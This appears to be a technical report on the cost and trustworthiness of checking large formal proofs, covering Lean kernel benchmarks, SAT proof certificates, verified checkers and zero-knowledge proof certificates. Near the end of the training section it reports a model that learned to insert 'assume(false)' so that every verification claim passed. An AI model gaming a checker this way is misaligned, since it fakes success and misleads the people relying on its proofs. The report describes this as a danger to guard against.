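### How large a proof would fill a day?

If checking time grows in proportion to file size, the official kernel would take 24 hours to check an export of about 250 GB, or 4.8 billion lines, which is 43 times the size of Mathlib's. In the same time, nano-lean would check about 8 TB, or 154 billion lines.

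The Fermat proof may not be far from the lower figure. If it really needs 230 GB of memory, and the official kernel uses as much memory per gigabyte of export as it does on Mathlib, the proof's export is about 140 GB. The official kernel could then check two such proofs in a day, and nano-lean could check nearly 60.

The estimate depends on proofs resembling Mathlib. The table applies the same calculation to other tests in the Arena. "cslib" is a computer science library, and the last four rows are much smaller files that are unusually hard to check for their size.

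| Test | Export size | Official kernel | Size that fills its day | nano-lean | Size that fills its day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 250 GB | 63 s | 8.1 TB |
| cslib | 2.3 GB | 9.4 min | 350 GB | 23 s | 8.8 TB |
| navier-stokes-euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 min | 190 GB | 16 s | 7.9 TB |
| reachability | 18.1 MB | 23.5 s | 67 GB | 1.8 s | 0.9 TB |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 2.9 GB | 0.4 s | 240 GB |
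| proj-applied-struct | 111 KB | 14.0 s | 0.7 GB | 0.001 s | 7.7 TB |
| unfold-before-literal-fallback | 66 KB | 14.5 s | 0.4 GB | 2.6 s | 2.1 GB |

For the three large files, the estimate stays within a factor of two for the official kernel and hardly changes for nano-lean. For the small files, it is far off. A 0.4 GB proof made of material like that in the last row would take the official kernel a full day to check, though it is only about a quarter the size of the Navier–Stokes export. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists two corner cases, of 24 and 32 KB, that the official kernel doesn't finish within the time limit.

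Much of this difficulty comes from the kernel rather than the proof. nano-lean checks "proj-applied-struct" about 11,000 times faster than the official kernel. On "unfold-before-literal-fallback", it is only 5.5 times faster, but another checker, kefir, is 4,240 times faster than the official kernel. As that test's name suggests, checking time depends heavily on when a kernel replaces a defined term with its definition, and a bad choice can start a long calculation that a better one would avoid. When a small file takes too long to check, it is therefore worth trying another kernel before concluding that the proof itself requires a lot of computation. Some proofs, such as those from SAT solvers, do contain an enormous number of steps, which a better kernel can't remove.

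Memory is the other limit, and the fast checkers reach it before time becomes a problem. On the large tests, the official kernel usually needs memory equal to 1.5 to 1.8 times the size of the export. A 250 GB export would need about 420 GB, which fits on a machine like the one Anthropic used for its build. "Con-leche" is an exception among the larger files, as its 669 MB export needs 7.0 GB.

nano-lean uses 5.0 GB on Mathlib, so at the same rate its 8 TB file would need nearly 7 TB of memory. On a machine with 512 GiB, it would run out at an export of about 650 GB, after less than two hours. Another checker, gruszka, uses only 2.7 GB on Mathlib and takes 77 seconds, but it would also run out well before the day was over.

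Dividing the work avoids both limits. To check one theorem, a kernel needs the definitions and the statements of the earlier theorems it uses, but not their proofs. The platform on which Claude wrote the Fermat proof works this way, compiling each proof against only the statements it relies on. Someone then has to confirm, as Anthropic's team did, that the pieces fit together and that no theorem depends on itself, directly or through other theorems. A proof that would take the official kernel a day on one machine might take about 15 minutes on 100 machines, plus the time each machine needs to load shared definitions.

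Downloading a proof file can take longer than checking it. At 100 megabits per second, the uncompressed Navier–Stokes export takes two minutes to download, while nano-lean checks it in 16 seconds. The 8 TB file would take more than a week to download. For a verifier with a fast kernel and a slow connection, a short certificate would save more time on the download than on the check.

### Are the fast checkers reliable?

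The three fastest checkers, nano-lean, gruszka and mathgraph, are also accurate. Like the official kernel, they reject all 97 invalid proofs and accept all 150 valid ones. The next fastest, sokonanoda, also accepts no invalid proofs, but it returns no result for three invalid proofs and one valid proof.

rpylean, a Python checker that gets through Mathlib in 96 seconds, is a warning. It accepts four of the invalid proofs. All four files are smaller than 13 KB, so good behaviour on 5.9 GB of honest mathematics reveals little about what a checker does with a small file that somebody designed to fool it. In all, nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. One of them is a kernel that an AI agent wrote entirely by itself, which also runs out of time on the large tests, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*.

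Checkers often gain speed by skipping work that seems unnecessary. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* gives a simple example from an earlier round. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. When sonanoda compares two expressions that contain proofs, it skips comparing what those proofs prove, on the grounds that the rest of each expression already determines this. The shortcut is sound if both expressions are well formed, but if another part of the checker lets a malformed expression through, the skipped comparison can't catch it. Sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs in that round, but its page still labels it experimental and not for production use.

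A perfect score is good evidence that a checker is free of ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand an attacker. The tests are public, and the Arena encourages authors to develop their checkers against them. An attacker would look for an input unlike any of the 97 tests. nanoda now has a perfect score, but it was one of the kernels that accepted a bogus proof in September.

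Running several independent kernels is a better defence, because disagreements between them expose bugs that no kernel would reveal alone, according to slides from Lean (2026). But some of the Arena's kernels are closely related. For instance, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a version of nanoda that Claude modified, so nanobruijn could have inherited nanoda's bugs. Running the official kernel, nanoda and the three fastest checkers one after another on the Navier–Stokes proof would take about 21 minutes on a single core.

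## Which formal proofs are expensive to check in full?

The largest AI-written Lean proof, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, probably takes the official kernel 10 to 25 hours to check. Some older proofs from exhaustive computer searches take years of processor time to check, and nearly all of their length is a record of the search.

### Proofs that record a search

In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. For each triple, two conditions, called clauses, require each group to contain at least one of the three numbers. A SAT (satisfiability)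 solver then searched for values that satisfy every clause.

When such values exist, the solver prints them, and checking them is easy. When none exist, the solver produces a proof in the form of a list of clauses. Each time it rules out a combination of values, it adds a clause forbidding that combination, and it finishes with the empty clause, which no values can satisfy. For the Pythagorean triples problem, the proof took up almost 200 TB, about 34,000 times the size of Mathlib's export.

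Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. An ordinary proof can be short because one step can cover infinitely many numbers, whereas a search record needs an entry for every dead end. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) uses the same method to find the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and a + b all share a colour. The answer is 160, and ruling out 161 took 11 trillion clauses.

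A sorting network sorts its inputs with a fixed sequence of comparisons. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2015) describes a search showing that a network for nine inputs needs 25 comparisons. The search built networks one comparison at a time and discarded a network whenever a relabelling of the inputs showed that another was at least as useful. Finding that relabelling could mean trying all 362,880 orderings of the nine inputs, but the search logged only the one that worked, so a checker tests just one per log entry. The log has nearly 70 million entries and takes up 27 GB.

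The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to prove it formally, involved a long numerical calculation to establish several hundred inequalities between functions of real numbers. In Davenport, Poonen and colleagues (2018), *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel*, Harald Helfgott explains the basic method for such inequalities. The computer calculates an interval certain to contain every value of one function over some range, and another interval for the other function. If the intervals overlap, it halves the range and tries again on each half. Ranges where the functions are close together need many halvings.

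The Flyspeck project divided its inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces, and Hales and his colleagues reported that checking them in the proof assistant HOL Light took about 5,000 processor-hours. HOL Light normally discards proof steps once it has checked them, so anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the calculation.

The largest recent cases are again SAT proofs. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) repeated the search behind the empty-hexagon theorem, which states that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. It also proved in Lean that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, and that 312 is the smallest number for which this holds.

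| Result | Size of the record | Search, in CPU-hours | Check, in CPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | almost 200 TB | 35,000 | 16,000 | Heule and colleagues |
| Schur number five | 2.18 PB, compressed | 123,000 | 137,000, after 180,000 to prepare the proof for checking | Heule |
| Nine-input sorting | 27 GB | over 88,000 | 164 | Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* |
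| Red and blue numbers up to 312 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 | Szeider |
| Empty hexagon | 174 TB | not given | about 21% of the search | Szeider |

The final check of the Schur proof took at least 5,000 times as long as the estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem. Even so, the computing is affordable. At the 2018 panel, Bjorn Poonen said a colleague had bought 300 core-years of cloud computing for about $20,000. At that price, preparing and checking the Schur proof would cost about $2,400. Sending the proof would be harder, since 2.18 PB takes five and a half years to download at 100 megabits per second.

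### Hints and trimming

Many solvers write their proofs in a format called DRAT, which lists the new clauses but not the reasons for them. To check a clause, a program assumes that it is false and follows the consequences until some earlier clause fails. The slow part is finding the right earlier clauses, possibly among millions. The newer LRAT format adds hints, which list those clauses in the order in which the checker needs them. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example:

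```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
5:  x                 hints: 1, 2
6:  (empty clause)    hints: 5, 3, 4
```

Lines 1 to 4 are the original problem. For line 5, suppose that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. For line 6, clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails. No values satisfy the four clauses. The checker has looked only at the clauses in the hints, and it would do the same in a proof with a trillion lines. Nobody has to trust the hints, because a wrong one can only make a step fail. (Both formats also allow steps that do not follow from earlier clauses but cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Solvers use them to exploit symmetries, such as swapping two colours.)

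Proofs also contain clauses that turned out to be useless. The program drat-trim removes many of them by working backwards from the empty clause and keeping only the clauses it depends on. Other lines in the proof tell the checker when it can delete a clause from memory. In a 491 GB proof that Szeider checked, the clauses in use at any one time never exceeded 0.2% of all clauses added.

In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp measured the effect of hints on 280 proofs from solver competitions. Their checker, which used an earlier hinted format, took 14 minutes in total, while drat-trim took 30 hours on the same proofs without hints. The 14 minutes exclude the time needed to generate the hints. For 260 of the proofs, a modified drat-trim took 67 hours to add hints, slightly longer than the 65 hours that an ordinary check took.

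Adding hints afterwards is therefore worthwhile mainly when several people will check the proof, or when the final checker is too slow to search for the relevant clauses itself. A solver can avoid the extra pass by writing the hints as it runs, since it already tracks which clauses it uses. CaDiCaL has done this since version 1.7.0.

A recent result in algebra suggests how much hints can shorten proof checking. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) describes a search for small number systems that obey the usual school rules for adding, multiplying and taking powers but break one further identity. For systems with 11 elements, the paper gives a projected time of more than 50 days to check a proof without hints, while a proof with hints took 50 minutes. The two proofs came from different solvers, so hints may not account for the whole difference.

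### Checkers that come with their own proof

drat-trim is a fast program that nobody has proved correct, and Philipp reports that it has a soundness defect, meaning that it can accept a bad proof. The remedy is a verified checker. Its authors prove in a proof assistant that whenever the program accepts a proof, the original clauses really have no solution. A kernel checks that short argument once, and the program then works through the terabytes at a much higher speed than a kernel could.

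Checking a proof with a verified program used to take much more computing time than checking it with an unverified one. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues spent 508 CPU-days regenerating the Pythagorean triples proof, 871 adding hints, and 2,608 checking the result with a verified program. The verified check took about four times as long as the original unverified check, though it used at most 67 MB of memory. The first verified LRAT checker already seemed faster. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) reports that it checked 68,667 new clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as drat-trim.

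By 2026, Philipp had a verified checker that was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread and faster on eight. AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications.

A verified checker can still have errors in anything its theorem doesn't cover. Philipp's team of agents altered the program to see which changes its verification would catch. In an early version, the verification missed a swap of the commands that report success and failure, which made the checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem now covers the choice between the two commands, but users still have to trust the code that prints the message.

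The sorting-network log shows how badly people can misjudge how long a check will take. An unverified Java program needed about six hours, but Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp estimated that their first verified checker would need 20 years. For each log entry, that checker searched a list of up to 18 million networks. They sorted the log in advance so that the checker could remove all the discarded networks in one pass, and replaced slow lists with search trees. They report that the improved program finished in 163.8 hours, about a thousand times faster than the estimate. The log still contained the same 70 million facts, so nearly all of the projected 20 years came from the way the first checker worked.

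### Dividing the work, and throwing the proof away

The large SAT searches split into independent cases. Heule divided the Schur problem into 10.3 million cases, each with its own proof, and added a 3 GB proof that the cases cover every possibility. Without that proof, there could be a solution in a case that was left out. Adding the hints and checking all the cases would take five or six days on the 2,400 processor threads that ran the search, if the work were spread evenly.

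Storage is a separate problem, usually avoided by not keeping the proof. In *Happy Ending* (2024), the original work on the empty hexagon, Heule and Scheucher had the solver send each clause straight to a verified checker running alongside it, which added little to the running time. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes a search with 343,896 cases, in which the computer checked each case's proof, computed its hash and deleted the proof, so only the hash is public.

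A hash can confirm that a second run produced the same file, but not that the file is a valid proof. Anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the search or trust the people who ran it. For the red and blue numbers, repeating the search and checking the proof takes about 5,100 CPU-hours, and only a fifth of that is checking.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek tried to avoid this by publishing a 68 GB file that describes how they split up the search for Pythagorean triples. Anyone with the file could regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 CPU-hours and check it in another 16,000. But according to Szeider, the link to the file no longer worked by August 2026.

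At the 2018 panel, Poonen asked what referees should do when a computation takes too much computing time to run more than once. A succinct argument is a plausible answer, because whoever ran the checker could use one to certify that it accepted a proof that has since been discarded. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) applies zero-knowledge techniques to proofs of this kind.

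### Running the calculation inside Lean

A verdict from an outside checker is not a Lean theorem, so a later Lean proof can't build on it. The most direct way to get a theorem is to turn every step of the SAT proof into part of a proof term. Mathlib has a command that does this, but when Szeider tried it on a 63 MB proof, it ran out of memory on a machine with 811 GB.

The alternative is proof by computation, which Lean's users also call reflection. It has three steps:

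1. The author writes a SAT proof checker as a function in Lean, and proves that if the function returns `true`, the clauses have no solution. The kernel checks this proof.
2. Lean runs the function on the particular clauses and the particular SAT proof.
3. Lean combines the answer `true` with the theorem from step 1 and concludes that these clauses have no solution.

The proof term stays short, however long the calculation is. The speed and safety of the check depend on what runs the function in step 2. With `decide`, the tactic in the proof that 3 is odd, the kernel runs it, which is safe but slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the function to machine code, runs that, and adds an axiom stating that the answer was `true`. The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation. Szeider's tool works this way and processed the 63 MB proof in 16 seconds.

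The speed requires trusting Lean's compiler and runtime, which are far larger than its kernel and which nobody has verified. Lean closed three routes to a proof of `False` in September 2026, and one of them relied on the runtime. A second kernel, the usual defence, does not help because it would be given the same axiom and have nothing to recompute. A strict list of permitted axioms would catch the shortcut but also reject legitimate proofs that use it.

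Szeider's theorem about red and blue numbers depends on 914,425 of these axioms. He argues that this is no worse than depending on one, since they all rest on the same compiler and runtime. That is true for a systematic compiler bug, but a rare fault, such as a memory error, has more chances to occur in 914,425 runs than in one.

The axioms can also contradict each other even when each looks fine on its own. Szeider's tool reads each SAT proof from a stream, and the axiom for each case refers to its stream by name. The version he used for the empty hexagon gave all 312,418 streams the same name, so the axioms all appear to describe a single stream, which makes them contradictory. Every check had succeeded, but Szeider does not claim the combined theorem, because anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. A later version gives each stream its own name, but he kept none of the proofs,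 so using it here would mean repeating the whole 174 TB search.

### Checking candidate proofs during training

AI companies also check large numbers of proofs while they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model proposes candidate proofs, a program tests them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Each candidate may be short, but a training run can produce millions.

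The kernel probably takes a small part of the total time. It accounts for about 4% of the time needed to build Mathlib, and Mario Carneiro wrote in a forum thread that the kernel's recheck is "usually not a bottleneck" (Ho 2024, *Time spent on checking proof terms*). Suppose a million candidates take ten seconds each, or about 2,800 core-hours in all. If the kernel's share is again 4%, it uses about 110 of those hours, and removing it would make the system only 1.04 times faster.

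The true share could be lower, because most bad candidates fail during elaboration and never reach the kernel. It could be higher for a model that relies heavily on `decide`, which makes the kernel do long calculations. In most cases, though, a company would gain more from speeding up elaboration or from abandoning slow candidates early.

A succinct argument would make such a system slower, because the company would still have to elaborate each candidate and run the kernel on it before producing a certificate. By then it would already know the result, and as both prover and verifier, it has nobody else to convince.

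A company that rents computers it doesn't trust comes closest to being an exception. It could require a certificate with each accepted proof, but it could also request the proof term and run the kernel itself. It would then skip elaboration and check only the candidates that succeeded.

A more serious danger in training is that the model learns to satisfy the checking program without proving anything. Philipp cites a research system in which a model learned to insert `assume(false)` into its programs. This makes the verification tool assume a contradiction, so every claim about the program then passes. Even with a certificate of the tool's run, the model would still have received its reward.

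## How is a proof checker wrapped in a succinct argument, and what has been built?

To certify that a checker accepted a proof, a prover has to express the checker's whole run as equations over a finite field. Adding or multiplying two field elements takes one equation, but comparing numbers, following a pointer through memory or choosing between many cases takes far more. A proof kernel does these things often. Developers have tried writing equations for Lean's rules by hand, getting them from a virtual machine, and redesigning the proof so that checking it is mostly algebra.

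### Lean's rules as a hand-made circuit

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first zero-knowledge SNARK for Lean proofs. In their example, Alice wants to convince the world that her secret program is safe. She has a Lean proof of this, but publishing it could leak details of the source code.

zkPi checks proofs with a circuit, a fixed set of equations. A kernel can keep calculating until it has an answer, but a circuit has no room for an open-ended search. The usual remedy is for the prover to search beforehand and give the circuit the result as a private input. The circuit then only has to confirm it, much as a checker confirms the hints in an LRAT proof.

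The main difficulty was dependent typing, in which types can contain expressions. When the kernel checked that 3 is odd, it had to unfold a definition and run a calculation to match the term's type with the statement. A circuit needs equations for every kind of step in such a comparison.

zkPi covers only part of Lean. As Luick, Kolesar and colleagues describe it in *ZKSMT* (2024), it handles functions, induction and algebraic data types (types defined by listing the ways to build their elements). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, point out that it omits quotient types and η-reduction, the rule that `f` is the same as the function sending x to `f x`. The first omission is serious for mathematics, because Mathlib uses quotients to construct the real numbers and finite sets.

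Given 4.5 minutes per theorem, zkPi succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib. The missing features probably explain some of the failures, and the time limit probably explains others. According to Laufer and colleagues, the certificates are short enough to fit in the margin of a book. The work later won the US National Security Agency's prize for cybersecurity papers. In *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, the agency praises it for protecting sensitive information in proofs about real systems, not for making proofs quicker to check.

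### An existing kernel inside a virtual machine

For a course project at MIT, Wang and colleagues wanted to cover all of Lean without designing a circuit. Their system, macroLean, runs nanoda inside SP1, a zkVM that imitates a RISC-V processor. They compile nanoda to RISC-V instructions once. For each theorem, the prover then does the following:

1. Lean's exporter writes the proof and everything it depends on to a file.
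2. A program outside the virtual machine parses the file, packs it into a binary format, and computes its hash.
3. SP1 runs nanoda on the packed file and produces a STARK, a type of succinct argument that relies on hash functions. The STARK takes up a few megabytes.
4. The prover runs SP1's STARK verifier as a circuit in PlonK, a system that makes very short zero-knowledge certificates. The result is a 4 KB certificate that a valid STARK exists.

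The prover can stop after step 3 if nobody needs secrecy or a very small certificate. Otherwise, the verifier receives the PlonK certificate together with four public items:

- The verifying key is a hash of the compiled checker. It stops a prover from using a doctored version of nanoda.
- `input_hash` is the hash of the packed proof file.
- `theorem_anchor` represents the theorem's statement. It stops a prover from proving one theorem and claiming another.
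- `num_declars` is the number of definitions, axioms and theorems in the file.

The verifier should compute the anchor from its own copy of the formal statement. The anchor also needs to fix the definitions the statement uses, or a prover could redefine `odd` and "prove" that 4 is odd.

Wang and colleagues changed little in nanoda. They removed its printing functions and its parallel mode, which SP1 does not support, and moved the parser outside the virtual machine to save time. They also replaced its settings file with fixed settings. This matters for security because the settings include the list of permitted axioms, and a prover who could edit that list could add the theorem as an axiom.

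PlonK hides the proof, but `input_hash` is public, and the scheme adds no randomness to the file before hashing it. Anyone who guesses the proof can therefore confirm the guess by packing it, hashing it and comparing the result with `input_hash`. This could reveal a short proof with few plausible candidates, but it is harmless for a long, original one.

The project tested three small theorems: that three negations imply one, that n + 0 = 0 + n, and that n + m = m + n. Each cell below gives their figures in that order. µLean is a second system from the same project.

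| Method | Time to generate | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, direct check | none | 1.2, 2.3, 2.6 ms | 3, 58, 61 KB |
| macroLean, STARK only | 11.9, 104.7, 120.3 s | 58, 151, 135 ms | 2.7, 4.2, 5.6 MB |
| macroLean, with PlonK | 909, 1,144, 957 s | 292, 274, 276 ms | 4 KB each |
| µLean | 3.4, 17.4, 66.9 s | 930, 602, 576 ms | 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 MB |

Lean checks a proof of n + m = m + n in 2.6 ms. The zero-knowledge version takes 276 ms to verify, about 100 times as long, and 957 seconds to generate, about 370,000 times as long (46,000 without PlonK). These ratios are high partly because the theorems are tiny, so fixed overhead takes up most of the time.

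The PlonK step adds 14 to 17 minutes for every theorem, because SP1's circuit for it always has 27.6 million constraints. The STARK step takes longer as the proof grows, so it would eventually take up most of the time. With PlonK, verification time and certificate size hardly change from one theorem to another, and the certificate is already about 15 times smaller than the Lean files for the two arithmetic theorems. Wang and colleagues say that checking directly is currently faster and that their system's main benefit is secrecy.

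### A smaller checker in a cryptographic language

µLean takes the opposite approach. Its checker is about 100 lines long, covers a much simpler logic than Lean's, and runs in Lurk, a Lisp-like language that produces SNARKs. The logic has functions, "for all", and a few built-in types such as the natural numbers. That is enough to state Fermat's Last Theorem, but not enough to translate ordinary Lean proofs automatically, so the project's members designed their own notation and rewrote proofs in it.

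To keep a proof private, the prover publishes a hash of the proof combined with a random secret. The SNARK then certifies that the prover knows a proof and secret that produce this hash, and that the checker accepts that proof for the public statement. Someone who guesses the proof can't check the guess against the hash without knowing the secret.

On the small tests, µLean generated certificates faster than macroLean, but its lead shrank as the theorems grew. From the first theorem to the third, µLean's generation time rose twentyfold, while macroLean's STARK time rose tenfold. µLean failed on the proof that √2 is irrational. Lurk seems to keep the whole record of a run in memory, and even a redesigned checker, whose running time grows in proportion to the proof's size, needed too much memory. Lurk also crashed on other complicated proofs because of internal bugs. The only obstacle Wang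 and colleagues met in applying macroLean to larger theorems was its speed.

Using an existing kernel therefore looks right for Lean. The general-purpose processor adds a lot of overhead, but a simpler logic only helps if people are willing to write their proofs in it.

### One certificate for all of Mathlib

*Ix*, an open-source platform, has the most ambitious goal of these projects. It aims to produce a certificate of about one kilobyte showing that all of Mathlib is correct, which anyone could verify in under 100 ms.

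Its developers created Aiur, a small functional programming language that compiles directly to equations for a STARK, so the system doesn't have to imitate a processor and nobody has to design a circuit by hand. The certificate covers a run of IxVM, a program that implements Lean's type-checking rules in Aiur.

Before checking anything, Ix converts Lean code into a format called ixon, which gives each declaration an address computed from its content. The address changes if the mathematics changes, but not if a bound variable is renamed. Declarations refer to each other by address, so a certificate about one address also fixes every definition that declaration depends on. macroLean's anchor needs to give the same protection.

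A single run over all of Mathlib would be very long. Sharding avoids this by dividing the library into parts, which separate GPUs can prove at the same time. Each certificate then shows that the declarations in its part are correct if the ones they rely on are.

Aggregation combines the certificates and removes their conditions. A program verifies two certificates, checks that one proves what the other assumes, and produces a new certificate that these checks passed. Combining the certificates for 1,000 parts into one takes 999 of these merges, in about ten rounds. Systems can also merge more than two at a time. The prover would then shrink the last certificate with Groth16, another system for very short SNARKs, as macroLean does with PlonK.

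A Groth16 certificate can be as small as 256 bytes. Fermat's marginal note has 262 characters, so a certificate of his theorem would just fit in the same space. The README describes a plan to demonstrate this with an older formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which still contains `sorry` in place of missing proofs. Claude's proof from August has no such gaps, but it still lacks a certificate.

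Ix is unfinished. It has commands for compiling a library, proving a single theorem, and proving and aggregating a whole library over several GPUs. The README's worked example proves one small theorem about vectors. The final Groth16 step appears only as something that would complete the construction. According to the README, the software is "pre-alpha" and "should not be used for any purpose".

Ix's developers have done more to verify their software than those of the other projects described here. Ix has a separate kernel with a proof that no set of declarations it accepts can contain a proof of `False`, assuming only the standard axioms. Its compiler also has a correctness proof, but neither proof covers IxVM.

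### Cutting a proof into independent blocks

The company Pi Squared wants to certify program runs by generating a formal proof that a program behaved correctly and then certifying that proof. One of its two proof formats is Metamath, a language with only 15 keywords. According to Pi Squared's *Math Proof Checker*, people have written more than 20 Metamath checkers, many just a few hundred lines long, which makes them easy to run in a zkVM.

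Even these small checkers were slow. The company's *zk benchmark* includes a Metamath checker run in several zkVMs. In one set of measurements, certifying an input of 39 symbols took 0.9 seconds and certifying one of 508 symbols took 25.6 seconds, so an input 13 times as large took 28 times as long. Another zkVM, Nexus, took 512 seconds on the smallest input.

Pi Squared's other format, the block model, changes the proof instead. Chen, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *A Logic-Programming Approach to Arithmetic Circuit Design*, demonstrate it on a proof that A implies A. First, every formula gets a number:

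```
1 = A            3 = 1 → 2        5 = 4 → 6
2 = 1 → 1        4 = 1 → 7        6 = 3 → 2
                                  7 = 2 → 1
```

The proof is then a set of five blocks. Modus ponens is the rule that one may conclude "Y" from "X" and "X → Y".

```
axiom                          gives 3    depth 0
axiom                          gives 4    depth 0
axiom                          gives 5    depth 0
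modus ponens on 5 and 4        gives 6    depth 1
modus ponens on 6 and 3        gives 2    depth 2
```

A small circuit can check each block alone. For the fourth block, it confirms that 5 is the formula "4 → 6". The circuit doesn't need to find where 5 and 4 came from, because a single test at the end confirms that everything the blocks used (5, 4, 6 and 3) is in the list of everything they proved (3, 4, 5, 6 and 2). This test, called a lookup argument, again compares polynomials at a random point.

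Because the blocks have no order, a dishonest prover could try to argue in a circle. "X → X" is easy to prove for any X. Modus ponens on "X → X" and "X" then gives "X", and the premise "X" would pass the lookup test because this same block added it to the list of proved formulas. The depth numbers prevent this by requiring a conclusion to have a greater depth than its premises, so no block can support itself, directly or through others.

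The prover could also cheat by giving one number two meanings, such as proving 9 as "A → A" and later using it as "A → B". To prevent this, each definition produces a tag. The prover supplies the tags again in sorted order, which puts any duplicates next to each other, and a polynomial test checks that the sorted list has the same entries as the original.

To get one short certificate, Chen and colleagues group the blocks into segments of identical shape and merge the segments by folding, a method from a system called Nova. Suppose that each segment contains one multiplication, x·y = w, and that two segments have 2·3 = 6 and 4·5 = 20. Take a random number r, say 10, and add ten times the second segment to the first. The result is x = 42, y = 53 and w = 206. These numbers don't satisfy x·y = w, but they do satisfy a looser equation:

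```
x·y = u·w + e,     with u = 1 + r = 11 and e = −40
```

The −40 is r times −4, which comes from the cross terms 2·5 + 4·3 − 20 − 6. The prover has to commit to the −4 before learning r. If the second segment had contained the false product 4·5 = 21, the same calculation would give −5 and e = −50, but the equation would hold only with e = −150. Whatever the prover commits to, the equation would hold despite the false product for at most two values of r. After many such merges, a single check covers all the segments.

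Chen and colleagues say that the block model is definitely better than running a proof checker in a zkVM. The principle is convincing, but their measurement is against ZKUNSAT, a purpose-built system for proofs from SAT solvers. Their system was 1.2 to 4.3 times slower than ZKUNSAT, though it works for many logics. For Lean, the difficulty would be the calculations that the kernel runs without recording them in the proof, because each step would need its own block.

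### Solver proofs in zero knowledge

*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes ZKUNSAT, which uses a proof format tailored to a logic with only one rule. ZKUNSAT assigns a number to each literal (a variable or its negation) so that a literal and its negation add up to 1. It then represents each clause as a polynomial whose roots are the numbers of the clause's literals.

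Take the field of integers from 0 to 100 again, and let x be 2, "not x" 100, y 3 and "not y" 99. Earlier, an LRAT checker derived "x" from "x or y" and "x or not y". With T as the polynomials' variable, the clauses become

```
x or y          (T − 2)(T − 3)
x or not y      (T − 2)(T − 99)
x               (T − 2)
```

The step is valid if the conclusion times (T − 3) is a multiple of the first clause and the conclusion times (T − 99) is a multiple of the second. Both conditions hold here. If the prover claimed "not x" instead, the first product would be (T − 100)(T − 3), which isn't a multiple of (T − 2)(T − 3). To show that one polynomial is a multiple of another, the prover supplies the quotient, and the two parties check at a random point that the quotient times the second polynomial equals the first. The real system uses a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, so a false match is extremely unlikely.

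This rule is slightly looser than the usual one because it also lets the conclusion contain extra literals. Adding literals can't make a true clause false, so the rule is still sound, and checking it takes less computation.

ZKUNSAT certified that several Linux and Windows drivers were safe for a limited number of loop repetitions, taking under five minutes for each driver. The largest proofs it completed took up to 3.1 hours. On a machine with 64 GB of memory, it ran out of memory on a proof with 600,000 steps. By comparison, the search for Schur number five produced 11 trillion clauses.

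ZKUNSAT isn't a succinct argument. The prover and verifier exchange messages throughout, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the number of proof steps and the length of the longest clause. A proof with 2,000 steps and up to 150 literals per clause required 76 MB, and one with 3,000 steps and up to 300 literals per clause required 210 MB. The system wouldn't help a verifier with little computing power. It keeps the proof secret from a verifier who could have checked it directly, and reveals only the number of steps and the greatest clause length.

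ZKSMT extends this work to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which programmers use to verify software. These solvers combine Boolean logic with facts about equality and integers. In an example from Luick and colleagues, a C function finds a value in an array and replaces it, and proving that the function never writes outside the array takes 1,041 steps.

ZKSMT resembles a processor whose instructions are rules of logic. It keeps one table of expressions and another of proof steps. For each step, it fetches the rule, the premises and the conclusion, checks that the rule applies, and confirms that the premises have lower step numbers than the step itself. At the end, it confirms that it has checked every step exactly once.

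ZKSMT does not have to check a proof's steps in their logical order, so it checks all the uses of one rule together. This avoids including the equations for every rule in every step, but the verifier learns how often the proof uses each rule, although not where.

ZKSMT took at most 39 seconds on verification problems from Microsoft's Boogie tool. Its largest successful test had 200,000 steps and took about three hours. Like ZKUNSAT, it is interactive, so its output can't convince a third party.

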